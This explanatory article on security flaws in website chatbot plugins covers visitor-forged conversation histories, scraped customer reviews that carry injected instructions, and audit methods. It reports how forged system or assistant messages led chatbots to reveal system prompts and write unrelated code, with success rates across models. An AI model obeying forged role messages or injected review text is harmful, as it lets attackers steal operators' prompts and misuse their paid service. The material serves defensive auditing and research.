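# Security flaws in website chatbot plugins: forged conversation histories and unchecked scraped content

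## How a website chatbot plugin puts a prompt together

A chatbot plugin is third-party software that adds a chatbot to a website. The chatbot's answers come from a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The model runs on the machines of a model provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that sells access through a programming interface (API). The website operator, the person or organisation that runs the site, installs the plugin and fills in some settings, but usually writes no code. Each time a visitor asks something, the plugin developer's software gathers text from several places, puts the pieces in order and sends them to the model as a single input, called the prompt.

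Much of the chatbot's security depends on how the plugin gathers the material for a prompt. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 plugins, labeled P1 to P17, and found two common flaws. Eight plugins accept a record of the conversation from the visitor's browser without checking it, and 15 collect customer reviews and comments along with the site's own text. Both flaws are easiest to understand by following one question through the system.

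### One question, from browser to answer

Suppose a visitor to a small online kettle shop opens the chat window and asks which steel kettles the shop has. The chatbot names a 1.7-litre model. The visitor then asks whether it works on an induction hob.

In the browser, a script from the plugin only draws the chat window, shows a greeting and sends what the visitor types to a server. The server needs facts about the kettle because the model's training gives it nothing reliable about this shop's stock. These facts are in a knowledge base, a store of text that the plugin collected earlier with a scraper. A scraper is a program that visits the site's pages and copies what is on them. When Kaya and colleagues ran the plugins' scrapers on several real web pages, the scrapers mostly stripped out the HTML, the markup that gives a page its structure, and kept all the visible text. Many plugins repeat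 the scrape on a schedule to keep the knowledge base up to date with the site.

The operator has written on the product page that the kettle suits gas and electric hobs. A customer has written in a review below that it works fine on induction. After the scrape, both statements are plain text in the same data store, without the markup that separated them.

Most plugins then use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to find stored text relevant to the question and add it to the model's input. Typically the software cuts the stored text into pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that pieces with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then turns the question into an embedding too and picks the pieces whose embeddings are closest. In their simulation of a plugin, Kaya and colleagues cut 35 product pages into pieces of 600 tokens (a token is a word or part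 of a word), with neighbouring pieces overlapping by 300 tokens. A piece of that length can easily hold the end of a product description and the first couple of reviews.

Some plugins skip the search and copy a whole document into the prompt. P2 can copy the page the visitor is viewing. P14 uses scraped text only to fine-tune the model, which means training it further.

With the passage in hand, the plugin builds its request. Model providers expect a list of messages, each with a role, a label that signals how much authority the message has. For the kettle question, a carefully built plugin would send something like this:

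| | Role | Content | Who wrote it | Where the plugin gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | system | Standing instructions: answer questions about the shop, decline the rest | The operator, often from the plugin developer's template | Plugin settings |
| 2 | assistant | The greeting | The operator or plugin developer | Conversation history |
| 3 | user | The question about steel kettles | The visitor | Conversation history |
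| 4 | assistant | The answer naming the 1.7-litre kettle | The model, one request earlier | Conversation history |
| 5 | user | The question about induction hobs | The visitor | The browser, just now |
| 6 | tool | A passage from the kettle's page | The operator (description) and a customer (review) | Knowledge base |

The first message is the system prompt, which operators rarely write from scratch. Kaya and colleagues obtained 219 system prompts from sites that use P1, the most popular plugin in the study, and 76% were minor variations on existing templates.

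The plugin passes the model's reply to the browser, where the visitor reads it. In this case the reply may well be yes, even though the only statement in the prompt that the kettle works on induction came from a customer.

The last message has the role "tool" because a tool is an outside function that the model can call, such as a knowledge base search or an order lookup. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes the usual sequence. The application lists the available tools in its instructions. To use one, the model produces a message addressed to that tool. The tool runs, its output joins the conversation as a new message, and the application calls the model again. This can repeat several times before the visitor gets an answer. Some tools only fetch information, but others send emails or change records, which may be hard to undo.

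P1 introduced tools in February 2025. By April, Kaya and colleagues had found 144 P1 chatbots with at least one tool switched on. Web search and appointment booking were the most common ready-made tools. Forty-two chatbots used tools that the site's own developers had defined for jobs such as order tracking.

### Who runs the server in the middle

The server that assembles the prompt may belong to the shop or to the plugin developer, and an auditor needs to know which.

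The study's seven plugins for WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites, all run on the site's own server and call the model provider directly. The operator opens an account with the provider, pays for usage and pastes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account, into the plugin's settings. The other ten plugins are hosted products that work on any site. With these, the browser connects to the plugin developer's server, which calls the model. The developer normally also manages the API keys, gives the operator a dashboard for settings and chat logs, and charges a subscription.

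Hosted products break down less often. In September 2024, Kaya and colleagues spot-checked 200 sites from their list and found a visible chatbot on 162. Of the 93 hosted chatbots, 86 worked, compared with 39 of the 69 that called the provider from the site's own server. The most common cause of failure was that the operator's OpenAI account had run out of quota.

An operator who holds the API key can open the provider's logs and read the messages that the plugin sent, with their roles, but an operator using a hosted product usually sees only what the dashboard shows. For most hosted plugins, the researchers had to work out the role of retrieved text by questioning the chatbot. A fix to a hosted product reaches every customer at once, whereas a fix to a WordPress plugin protects only the sites that install the update.

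The word "plugin" can be confusing because it also refers to extensions inside an assistant such as ChatGPT, where an outside company adds a function to a product that OpenAI runs. OpenAI classes a custom version of ChatGPT as a third-party extension within its own product, and a customer service chatbot on a shop's site as a third-party application built on its API. OpenAI manages the conversation in ChatGPT, but the plugin manages it on the kettle shop's site, so mistakes in managing it there are flaws in the plugin.

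### Why the history travels with every question

The visitor's second question was whether "it" works on induction. Without the earlier messages, the model could not work out what "it" refers to, because the model keeps no memory between requests. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request as independent and stateless. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* likewise tells developers to send the full conversation history every time. Someone therefore has to store that history between questions.

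Three plugins in the study keep a connection to the browser open (a WebSocket) and store the conversation history with it. The other 14 use ordinary web requests, which carry no memory either, so they have to store the history somewhere else. Kaya and colleagues saw three solutions. A plugin can keep the history on a server, either the site's or the plugin developer's. It can use the model provider's storage. OpenAI, for instance, can keep a conversation under an identifier, and Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, though its threads expire five minutes after the last request. Or the plugin can leave the history in the visitor's browser, which sends it back with each new question.

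If the conversation history stays in the browser, no server has to store it. But visitors control their own browsers, and anyone with modest technical skill can edit a request before it is sent. In the kettle example, a visitor could change messages 2 to 4 in the table. They could rewrite message 4 so that the chatbot appears to have promised a refund, or add a message under another role. History forging means sending a chatbot a history that contains messages that never occurred.

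The model provider will not catch forged messages. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant turns need not have come from its model, Claude, and OpenAI also lets developers send assistant messages that its model never generated. This has legitimate uses, such as the greeting in message 2 and the sample exchanges developers often write to show a model the style they want. But the provider cannot tell these messages from forged ones, so any check has to happen in the plugin.

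### What the role labels do

A forged message matters more under some roles than others because providers train their models to give some roles priority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which proposed this training, compared the models of its day to a computer that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with full access to the machine, no matter who supplied the instruction. Operating systems solved that problem with levels of privilege, and the paper proposed the same for language models, so that when two instructions conflict, the model follows the more privileged one. In the usual order, which *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) also describes, system messages rank above user messages, and user messages rank above tool output.

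The order of priority matters only when instructions conflict. If the kettle shop's visitor asks for a short answer, the model should give one, because nothing in the system prompt forbids it. If the visitor asks for a Python program and the system prompt restricts the chatbot to kettles, the model should follow the system prompt. Both the letter and the spirit of the higher-priority instruction count, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

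OpenAI's names for the levels differ slightly from everyone else's. In the *Model Spec*, "system" messages come from OpenAI, and the operator's standing instructions are "developer" messages, one level down. User messages rank below those. Assistant messages, tool output and text quoted inside other messages have no authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* do not list the order of authority among the main changes in the August 2026 revision of the *Model Spec*. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document.

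The hierarchy works only if the role labels are correct. A model receives the whole list as one long run of tokens, including tokens that mark the roles, and cannot independently check who wrote what. According to OpenAI's specification, a model reached through the API cannot tell whether there is an end user separate from the developer. Whoever sets a message's label therefore determines how much authority the model gives it. Kaya and colleagues point out that changing a single token, from user to system, gives a hostile instruction the operator's rank. The change also puts the model in a situation its training did not cover, since the training examples show users trying to override the system prompt from the user role.

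A plugin can assign the wrong labels even if no attacker alters the request. Several plugins in the study add retrieved passages to the system prompt or send them as separate system messages. At the kettle shop, that would give a customer's review the same standing as the operator's instructions. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* warns developers against this and tells them to keep retrieved documents and web content in tool results.

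That page also describes a change that makes part of the 2025 study out of date. The Claude and Gemini models in the study accepted only one system message, at the top, and a request with a second one usually produced an error. Newer Claude models, including Claude Opus 5.5, accept system messages partway through a conversation, subject to rules about where they can appear. When instructions conflict, the later system message takes precedence. So a plugin that forwards the browser's message list to one of these models unfiltered could let a visitor insert a system message that takes precedence over the shop's system prompt. An auditor should not assume that Claude will still reject a second system message.

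### Prompt injection, and what a check can establish

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions that its operator did not authorise. Attackers have long typed database commands into web forms, which works when a program takes instructions and data through the same channel. Language models have the same weakness because they take all their input through one channel.

The injection is direct if the user sends the instructions. A visitor to the kettle shop's website might attempt this by typing a demand for free computer code into the chat window, or by forging a system message that makes the same demand. The injection is indirect if the instructions arrive in retrieved text. For example, someone posts a kettle review that contains instructions for the chatbot, the scraper collects it, and the next person to ask about that kettle gets a manipulated answer. The review can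 keep affecting visitors for as long as it stays in the knowledge base.

The injected instruction may be harmless. Writing a short program hurts nobody, for example, but the operator set up the chatbot to sell kettles and pays for the model's time. This distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get past the model provider's safeguards, whether or not an operator is involved.

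Defences against injection often rely on a check, and it is easy to expect too much of one. An integrity check tests that nobody has altered or invented data since a trusted party produced it. In the kettle conversation, it can establish that the chatbot did name the 1.7-litre model. Provenance concerns who wrote the data, such as whether the operator or a customer wrote the sentence about induction. Truth concerns whether the kettle does heat up on an induction hob.

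Text in a prompt often has integrity, trusted provenance or accuracy without having all three. A history can pass its integrity check and still contain a mistake by the model. A customer review in the knowledge base may be an exact copy and may be correct, but the operator cannot vouch for it. The operator's own description has the best possible provenance but could be three years out of date. A visitor's message can be genuine, unaltered and correctly labelled, and still contain an injection.

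### How many sites use these plugins

Kaya and colleagues measured adoption by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for traces that the 17 plugins leave in a page's HTML. They found 10,417 sites in the archive's August 2024 snapshot, about 0.027% of the domains in it. They found 17,474 in the April 2025 snapshot. Of these, 5,266 used the WordPress plugins and 12,208 used the hosted ones.

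That is a rise of 68% in eight months, though part of it may be because two plugins, P6 and P8, have no figure for August 2024. They account for nearly 1,200 of the later sites, and without them the rise is about 56%.

A trace in the HTML does not guarantee a working chatbot. Only 125 of the 200 sites in the spot check had one, and if that share held across the August 2024 list, roughly 6,500 of the sites on it had working chatbots. The count also excludes small plugins, customer service platforms for larger companies such as Zendesk and Intercom, and site builders such as Wix whose chat features are hard to detect from outside. It stops in April 2025, after almost linear growth in the number of sites since January 2023. If that growth continued, the total in late 2026 is probably well above 17,474.

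Most sites on the 2024 list are small, and only 7.5% are among the million most popular domains. The sites use 93 languages, but 81% are in English, Spanish, German, French or Portuguese. Online shops account for only about a tenth. The rest include health and finance sites, universities, charities, local governments and a few international airports.

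## Planning an audit of chatbot plugins

An auditor can do most of the work away from the live site by listing the plugins in use, installing each one on a private copy of a site, and recording its traffic and settings before deciding what to try on a live chatbot. A shop checking its own chatbot may have only one plugin to list. Researchers measuring how common a flaw is need lists of both plugins and sites, and how they build those lists limits what they can conclude.

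### Choosing the plugins

Kaya and colleagues searched the WordPress plugin marketplace for "ChatGPT Chatbot" and narrowed the 116 results to seven plugins. They dropped plugins that had fewer than 50 installations, did not use a language model, or used one to write content for the site instead of talking to visitors. They also dropped any that did not run reliably on their test site or did not let operators customise the chatbot with the site's own data.

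They found hosted products through search engines and blog posts that compare chatbots, and kept ten. They left out three more, used on about 300 sites in total, because none offered a free tier or a short subscription for testing.

The study excluded site builders such as Wix only because their chatbots are hard to detect. It excluded Zendesk, Intercom and similar platforms on the grounds that they are more expensive, more complex and generally less prone to these flaws. The last point may be right, but the study did not test it.

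Eight of the 17 plugins accept an unchecked history, but this does not mean that about half of all website chatbots do. The share that scrape third-party content, 15 of 17, is even harder to generalize. It is high partly because the researchers kept only those WordPress plugins that let operators add site data. A plugin's absence from the 17 is also no evidence that it is safe.

An earlier audit, *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2024), was much easier to start because its plugins were all in one store, which OpenAI ran for ChatGPT. It examined the 268 plugins in the store on June 6, 2023. Each came with a manifest, which described the plugin to users and to the model, and a specification of the data it exchanged. The researchers checked these files against a list of possible attacks, installed the plugins that looked risky, and revised the list as they learned more. They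 found 35 plugins with the potential to harvest users' data and 27 with the potential to hijack users' accounts on other services. One plugin, for writing Amazon product descriptions, instructed ChatGPT to always reply in English, and ChatGPT did so for the whole session even if the user never used the plugin.

OpenAI has since replaced those plugins with Actions, which have a similar structure and are part of GPTs, the custom versions of ChatGPT. The counts are therefore out of date, but reading the documentation first and then trying the product is still a good method. The two audits also considered different attackers. Iqbal and colleagues examined what a plugin could do to its users, whereas Kaya and colleagues assumed that the plugin developer was honest and examined what an ordinary visitor could do to the chatbot.

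### From markers to working chatbots

Kaya and colleagues found sites in the Common Crawl archive by matching each plugin to a marker, a distinctive piece of HTML such as a folder path containing the plugin's name.

How often an audit finds chatbot plugins depends heavily on which domains it searches. For *Wild Chatbots*, a poster from an early stage of the same project, Landerer, Martinez and colleagues searched about four million of the ten million most prominent domains for 20 plugins. They found 3,094 sites, or about one domain in 1,300. The full study searched 38.3 million domains for 17 plugins and found about one in 3,700. The plugin lists differ, but domain popularity probably explains most of the gap, since 783 of the full study's sites were among the million most popular domains, which is again about one in 1,300.

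For their September 2024 spot check, the researchers picked 200 sites at random from the August list and asked four questions about each.

| Question | Sites that passed | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the site online? | 195 | 97.5% |
| Is the marker still in the HTML? | 180 | 90% |
| Can a visitor see a chatbot? | 162 | 81% |
| Does the chatbot answer? | 125 | 62.5% |

Fifteen of the sites that were still online had lost the marker within weeks. Another 18 had the plugin's code but no visible chatbot, apparently because the operator had switched it off or set it up wrongly. The last step eliminated the most sites, because 37 visible chatbots did not work, which no search of the HTML could have revealed. Of these, 13 had operators who had run out of OpenAI quota, two relied on a model that the provider had retired, and two had no model selected.

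With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the August 2024 list probably included between 5,800 and 7,200 working chatbots. WordPress sites made up 42% of the sample but 34% of the list, and their chatbots failed more often. Correcting for this raises the central estimate from about 6,500 to 6,700.

The study found markers of a plugin that accepted an unchecked history on about 8,000 sites. At the spot check's rate, about 5,000 of those sites had a working chatbot. A chatbot that has run out of quota will work again as soon as the operator pays.

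Checking more sites by hand would be slow, and automating the check is hard. Plugins load in different ways, are sometimes embedded in frames, and sometimes require an email address or consent before the chat starts. The researchers wrote automated checks for only three popular plugins and found working chatbots on 76% of P1's sites, 53% of P2's and 96% of P4's. For P2, the share rose to 74% among the 100,000 most popular domains, so a marker count seems to be most accurate for the most visited sites.

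An operator can search its own sites for the same markers, which may turn up a plugin that a former employee installed. A plugin with no visible chatbot also belongs on the list, because its server may still be answering requests.

### Installing each plugin on a private site

Kaya and colleagues installed all 17 plugins on their own WordPress site, filled the site with product pages from popular online shops, and connected each chatbot to an OpenAI model, which every plugin supports. They then chatted as a visitor would and read the requests and responses between browser and server.

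Anyone can inspect a plugin's network traffic with a browser's developer tools. The auditor should note where each request goes, whether it includes earlier messages, and whether those messages have role labels. Some flaws are visible without any attack. P7, P8, P16 and P17 exposed the operator's system prompt in plain text. P12 called OpenAI directly from the visitor's browser, so anyone who looked at the traffic could copy the operator's API key and run up charges on the account.

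The auditor should record the model, the system prompt, the greeting, the tools and the sources of site data. Defaults deserve the most attention because many operators keep them: 31% of the system prompts collected from live sites were exact copies of a known template. The auditor should also record the plugin's version and the date, since the developer of a hosted product can change it without notice.

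Comparing the plugin's own log with the traffic is also worthwhile. The dashboards of all eight plugins that accepted forged histories recorded the original greeting even if the request had replaced it, and they left out system messages. An operator who checked these logs for past attacks would have found no sign of the forgery.

When a plugin is hosted, the auditor's test site is private, but the plugin developer's server also handles other customers. The auditor should therefore look for a bug bounty program, which invites outsiders to test a product within set rules, or else ask the developer for permission. Testing from one's own account lowers the risk but does not remove it. A legal expert interviewed for *Where Are the Red Lines?*, by Hantke, Roth and colleagues, thought that testing with a dummy account might not be a crime in Germany but could still breach a service's terms.

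### Why ordinary scanners miss these flaws

An audit needs more than a standard vulnerability scan of the private copy. P2 and P7, the two most popular WordPress plugins in the study, each have more than ten entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities (CVEs), for common web flaws such as SQL injection, where text from a visitor runs as a database command. So people had examined both plugins closely, yet for nearly two years nobody reported that visitors could forge the conversation history, until Kaya and colleagues did so in October 2024.

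A conventional scanner typically sends input that no honest visitor would send, such as a fragment of a database command, and watches for an error, a delay or a change in the page. A request with a forged history has the format and fields the plugin expects, its messages are ordinary sentences, and the server responds normally. The scanner cannot detect that the conversation never took place, because it has no record of the real one. Any effect appears in the wording of the chatbot's answer, which can differ from one run to the next. A tool that checks a plugin's version against the catalogue will also miss the flaw unless somebody has already reported it.

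Guidance written for AI systems is more relevant. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes open guidance on software security, again put prompt injection first in its 2026 list of the ten main risks for language model applications, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends that testers of AI agents list every tool, data source and external input before the first test, then try prompt injection on each input. It recommends testing single messages and longer conversations separately, because a chatbot that resists one hostile message may give in after several. It also recommends separate tests for retrieval. Testers should first check that controls work under normal use, since otherwise they cannot tell whether an attack broke a control or it never worked.

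All of this suits website chatbots, but an audit of them also needs to cover the conversation history. The guidance's examples of external inputs are user input, retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages between agents. An auditor who copies that list could easily forget the history, which looks like the application's own data but may come from the visitor's browser.

OWASP also has an AI Testing Guide with separate tests for direct and indirect prompt injection, although it still classes the guide as an incubator project. OWASP (2026) has updated its guide to the market for commercial products, where large security companies have been buying specialists, with Check Point now owning Lakera and Zscaler owning SPLX. Before paying for a commercial tool, an auditor should check whether it can edit the raw request, because a tool that can only send messages through the chat window tests only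 the user role.

### What to try on live sites

A private copy cannot show how real operators configure their chatbots or whether customers' reviews already reach those chatbots. Kaya and colleagues therefore studied live sites, under limits they set themselves. They planted no content and instead checked whether reviews reached the chatbots by asking about ones that customers had already posted. They identified which tools were switched on from details that P1 leaked in its page code and traffic, because asking a chatbot about its tools might have triggered one. They did not probe the operators' custom tools at all.

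The researchers kept every conversation to a temporary session and changed nothing on the sites except to add entries to the plugins' logs. They put their contact details in each request's User-Agent header, which identifies the program making the request. The address they scanned from led to a public page that described the research and explained how to opt out. They kept the data within the team. Most of these steps are standard in network research, and *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) recommends similar steps for scanning other people's servers.

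The rule against planting content has good support among the people it protects. Hantke and colleagues surveyed 119 operators of websites and servers about five hypothetical studies. In one, a researcher stored a test script on a site, where it ran in other visitors' browsers and reported back. Of the operators, 39.5% were comfortable with this and 49.6% were not. A planted review containing instructions for a chatbot is similar because it also stays on the site and affects people outside the test.

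Extracting the system prompts is harder to defend. Kaya and colleagues got 219 of them by sending forged messages to chatbots on 300 randomly chosen sites that used P1, without the operators' consent. The study notes that such prompts may be confidential and that some operators pay specialists to write them. The opt-out probably helped little, since an operator has to notice a test before objecting to it. P1 is a hosted product, so the forged messages and the contact details sent with them went to the plugin developer's server, not the site operator's.

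The survey suggests that many operators would have minded having their system prompts extracted. When a hypothetical researcher only made the database pause to check for SQL injection, 69.7% of respondents were comfortable. When the researcher went on to read the database's structure, 37.8% were. Extracting a system prompt is more like the second case, because it takes internal information after the flaw has been proven.

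The researchers defend their approach as a balance between usefulness and caution. Existing collections of system prompts did not show what operators of web chatbots write, so without real examples the laboratory experiments might have tested unrealistic prompts. The researchers also reported the flaw to P1's developer through its bug bounty program. Little harm seems to have followed, since most of the prompts were near copies of public templates and the usual changes added nothing sensitive. But nobody could know that before reading them, and it is doubtful that a plugin developer can consent on its customers' behalf by running a bug bounty program. There was good reason to collect some real prompts, but less reason to approach 300 sites, because 100 would probably have shown the same few templates dominating.

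Asking site operators for permission first would have been difficult. Hantke and colleagues emailed 200,000 website addresses to recruit for their survey. About 159,000 messages bounced, and the survey page recorded 291 visits. At that rate, emailing all of P1's roughly 4,000 sites would have drawn about six replies. A request passed on by P1's developer might have drawn many more, but the operators who agreed would probably have been more security-minded than most.

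The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy listed one concern, about how well the proposed defences would withstand determined attackers, and did not list ethics. This is limited evidence that the study's methods were ethical, because the leading security conferences still have no common ethics standard, as Hantke, Dralle and Mrowczynski found in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026). *Dancer in the Dark* (2025), a web security study that also tested live sites without consent, had a review board's approval but still warned readers not to use it as a template, a warning that would also apply to the prompt extraction.

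The law is also uncertain. The German lawyers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues described a gray zone with no public court rulings as of August 2023, and they thought civil claims for damage were a bigger risk than prosecution. In the United States, the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in February 2025 for extracting its system prompts. The claims included computer fraud, breach of contract and theft of trade secrets (Bloomberg Law, *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit*, 2025). Pathway replied that prompting a public interface is lawful reverse engineering (JD Supra, *Defending the Algorithm*). After Doximity bought Pathway, OpenEvidence dropped the suit and planned to pursue the allegations in its case against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). OpenEvidence and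 Doximity settled in October 2026, without a verdict on Pathway's argument (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

An auditor who works for the operator can avoid most of these problems, because the operator can give written permission for tests on its own site and copy the system prompt from the plugin's settings.

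## Testing whether a visitor can forge the conversation history

When a visitor asks a question, the browser sends a request to the plugin's server, which then sends the assembled prompt to the model provider. Earlier messages are expected in the prompt, but they are a warning sign in the browser's request because the visitor can rewrite them there. An auditor has to check whether the browser's request includes the conversation history and, if so, whether the server accepts messages it never issued.

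### Reading the traffic

The auditor can usually tell where a plugin stores the conversation history by asking four or five questions on the private installation and comparing the requests. One question is not enough because the first request contains little history.

| Where the history is | What the browser sends with the fifth question | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The site's or plugin developer's server | The new question and a conversation identifier | Whether a stranger can use the identifier |
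| The model provider's storage | Usually the same | The same |
| An open WebSocket connection | The new question, over a connection that is already open | Whether old messages travel over the connection too |
| The browser | The new question and some or all of the earlier messages | Whether the server accepts altered messages |

If the requests grow with every question, the browser is probably sending the history, even if the plugin encodes it. The cases in the first two rows look the same from the browser. An operator with the API key can tell them apart in the provider's logs, but the difference hardly matters here, because the visitor cannot edit the stored messages by changing a request.

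Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) makes the same distinction. It describes an attack that inserts one invented assistant message into a conversation, and lists Copilot and ChatGPT as not susceptible because they keep the conversation on their own servers.

A chat history stored on a server still needs protection. In July 2026 Rapid7 (2026) listed a flaw in WPBot, a WordPress chatbot plugin, that let anyone delete stored chat records without logging in. The plugin did not check whether the person sending a user identifier was entitled to that user's records. This flaw allowed only deletion, but a similar missing check on a function that writes messages would allow forging. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) treats every stored history as something an attacker might write to, whether through the database, middleware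 or memory shared by several AI agents. So when the browser sends only an identifier, the auditor should copy it into a second browser session and see whether the chatbot continues the first conversation.

### Changing a message and watching what happens

When a request includes old messages, the server may discard them and use its own copy, or check them before use, so their presence alone doesn't prove a flaw. A tester can change one of the messages to find out whether the server does either.

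Suppose the request with the induction question also contains the chatbot's earlier answer, which named a 1.7-litre kettle. On the private installation, the auditor changes that answer to name a 2.3-litre kettle, which the shop does not sell, and replaces the final question with one that asks which size the chatbot mentioned. If the reply is 2.3 litres, the server passed on a message that it never issued. A control request asks the same new question but leaves the earlier answer at 1.7 litres. Answers vary from run to run, so each version needs several runs.

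The next test checks whether the server accepts the system role from the browser. The auditor writes the real system prompt on this installation and can include a harmless rule, such as always replying in English whatever the visitor asks. The auditor then sends one request with an added system message asking for replies in French, and another that asks for the same thing in a user message. If the replies switch to French only when the message is labeled as system, the server is accepting that role. If they switch in both cases, the model is bad at following the rule, and the auditor needs a different rule.

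With a WordPress plugin, the auditor can check the provider's logs for the forged message and its role instead of inferring them from the chatbot's wording.

A plugin can have this flaw even if the test ends in a refusal or an error message. The server may pass on a forged message that the model ignores, and a change of model could then expose the flaw. An error may come from the model provider rather than the plugin. With the Claude and Gemini models that Kaya and colleagues tested, P2 usually returned the provider's error if a visitor added a system message, but with an OpenAI model the same plugin let the forged message through. An auditor who gets an error should repeat the test with a model that accepts several system messages.

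The auditor should alter old messages as well as recent ones, as a case outside the 17 plugins shows. Pen Test Partners, a security firm, tested the train operator Eurostar's customer service chatbot under the company's vulnerability disclosure program. CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* reports that the browser sent the entire history on every turn, and that some messages had a cryptographic signature to show they had passed a content check. But according to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*, the server properly validated only the most recent messages, so a visitor could put new instructions in an older one. The server also did not properly verify conversation and message identifiers. Eurostar had not connected the chatbot to its customer database, which limited the damage.

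An auditor who only checked for signatures in that traffic would have passed the chatbot. One who altered only the latest message would probably have passed it too. A thorough test changes the oldest message, a middle one and the newest, deletes a message, and copies a message from one conversation into another. The copying test is needed because a message can carry a valid signature from a different chat.

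### Eight plugins and about 8,000 sites

Of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined, eight had the browser send back some or all of the history (P1, P2, P4, P7, P11, P12, P16 and P17), and none of the eight verified it. The other nine kept the history elsewhere, so in this sample an auditor could have identified every plugin with the flaw from the traffic alone. An auditor should still run the test, as Eurostar's incomplete checks show.

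Seven of the eight plugins accepted forged messages under both the system and assistant roles. P7 accepted them only under the assistant role, which still lets a visitor invent statements by the chatbot.

None of the eight dashboards showed the forgery, but operators of P2, P7 and P12 could at least have found the forged messages in their model provider's logs, if they had thought to look. The other five are hosted products, whose operators had no such logs. (P2 has since added a warning to its own log.)

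The figure of about 8,000 sites comes from the August 2024 list. By December 2024, the developer of P1, the most popular plugin, had moved the history to its server, which took P1 off the list. The number of sites with markers of the other seven plugins rose from about 3,800 in August 2024 to about 5,700 in April 2025.

| Plugin | Sites with its marker, April 2025 |
|---|---|
| P2 | about 3,400 |
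| P4 | about 1,000 |
| P7 | 610 |
| P11 | 439 |
| P12 | 203 |
| P16 | 18 |
| P17 | 13 |
| Total | about 5,700 |

In the spot check of 200 sites, 46% of the WordPress sites and 74% of the hosted ones had a working chatbot. Applying those shares to all of these sites gives about 3,000 working chatbots. Using the higher shares that separate automated checks found for P2 and P4 gives about 3,500. Both estimates assume that chatbots broke down as often in April 2025 as they had the previous autumn.

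P2 accounts for about 60% of the remaining exposure, so fixing it would reduce exposure more than fixing all the other plugins combined. But the fix would protect only the sites that install the update.

The number of sites exposed in late 2026 is uncertain. Continued growth would raise the figure, and any repairs since the study appeared in November 2025 would lower it. Giovanny and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still cite the eight plugins as evidence that production systems have this flaw. The figure also excludes chatbots built some other way, including Eurostar's.

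### What leaked from 300 live chatbots

To test what forging achieves in practice, Kaya and colleagues tried to extract the system prompts of 300 randomly chosen chatbots that used P1, before its developer fixed the flaw. They tried three approaches. The first kept the chatbot's real greeting and asked for the system prompt. The other two added a forged message telling the model to reveal its instructions when asked, then sent a short user message to trigger the disclosure. One used the system role for the forged message, and the other used the assistant role.

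The plain request worked on 1% of the chatbots. The forged system message worked on 56% and the forged assistant message on 55%. Altogether, 219 of the 300 chatbots (73%) revealed their prompts. When an attempt failed, it was usually because the model refused.

The two forged roles worked equally often, but not always on the same chatbots. Judging by the totals, roughly 100 of the 219 chatbots leaked their prompt in response to only one of the two forged messages. Testing only the system role would have missed nearly a quarter of the chatbots that leaked.

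The researchers had no copies of the real prompts to compare with the answers, so they counted an answer as a leak if it contained at least three sentences that read like a system prompt (commands in the second person, a role for the chatbot, rules about what to avoid). A model can invent text like that, but most of the extracted prompts closely matched published templates, which would be very unlikely if the models had made them up. Most of the leaks were therefore probably real.

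The jump from 1% to 56% doesn't isolate the effect of the forged role, though, because the plain request also lacked the instructions that pushed the model to comply. Some of the 56% might have leaked even if a visitor had typed those instructions into the chat window. A fair comparison would keep the wording the same and change only the role.

### The same words under three roles

Kaya and colleagues made that comparison in a local simulation of a plugin, in which a chatbot played a sales agent for a water bottle brand. They tested 11 models: five from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and three from Google. For the system and assistant roles, they put the hostile instructions in a separate forged message, followed by a short user question. For the user role, they put the instructions and the question together in one user message, which is all a visitor can do if the plugin prevents forging.

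One task was to extract the system prompt, and this time the researchers could check the answer against the real one. Another was to make the sales agent write a short Python program, which represents any unintended use that the operator has to pay for. About 97% of the prompts collected from live sites included an instruction to turn away questions outside the chatbot's purpose, which a sales agent would violate by writing code.

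The researchers repeated both tasks with three system prompts. The weakest told the chatbot to be a helpful sales agent but set no strict limits. It was based on a template that 36% of the live prompts followed. The hardened prompt, based on a template that 33% followed, told the chatbot not to do anything unrelated to its role. The third prompt added an explicit ban on coding to the hardened one. The researchers ran every combination of model, prompt, role and task 10 times.

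Only the five OpenAI models accepted extra system messages, so the effect of the system role can be seen only in those models. Their average successes out of 10 were as follows.

| Task | System prompt | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | User message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Weakest | 5.4 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Extraction | Hardened | 6.0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Extraction | Hardened, with coding ban | 6.0 | 3.2 | 0 |
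| Coding | Weakest | 9.8 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Coding | Hardened | 6.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Coding | Hardened, with coding ban | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |

The difference was clearest in the coding task with the weakest prompt, where the five models wrote the program in 49 of 50 runs when the instructions came in a forged system message and in none of 50 when they came from the user. Overall, the study reports that forging increased success three- to eightfold. That ratio can't be calculated for coding on the OpenAI models, because the user message never worked.

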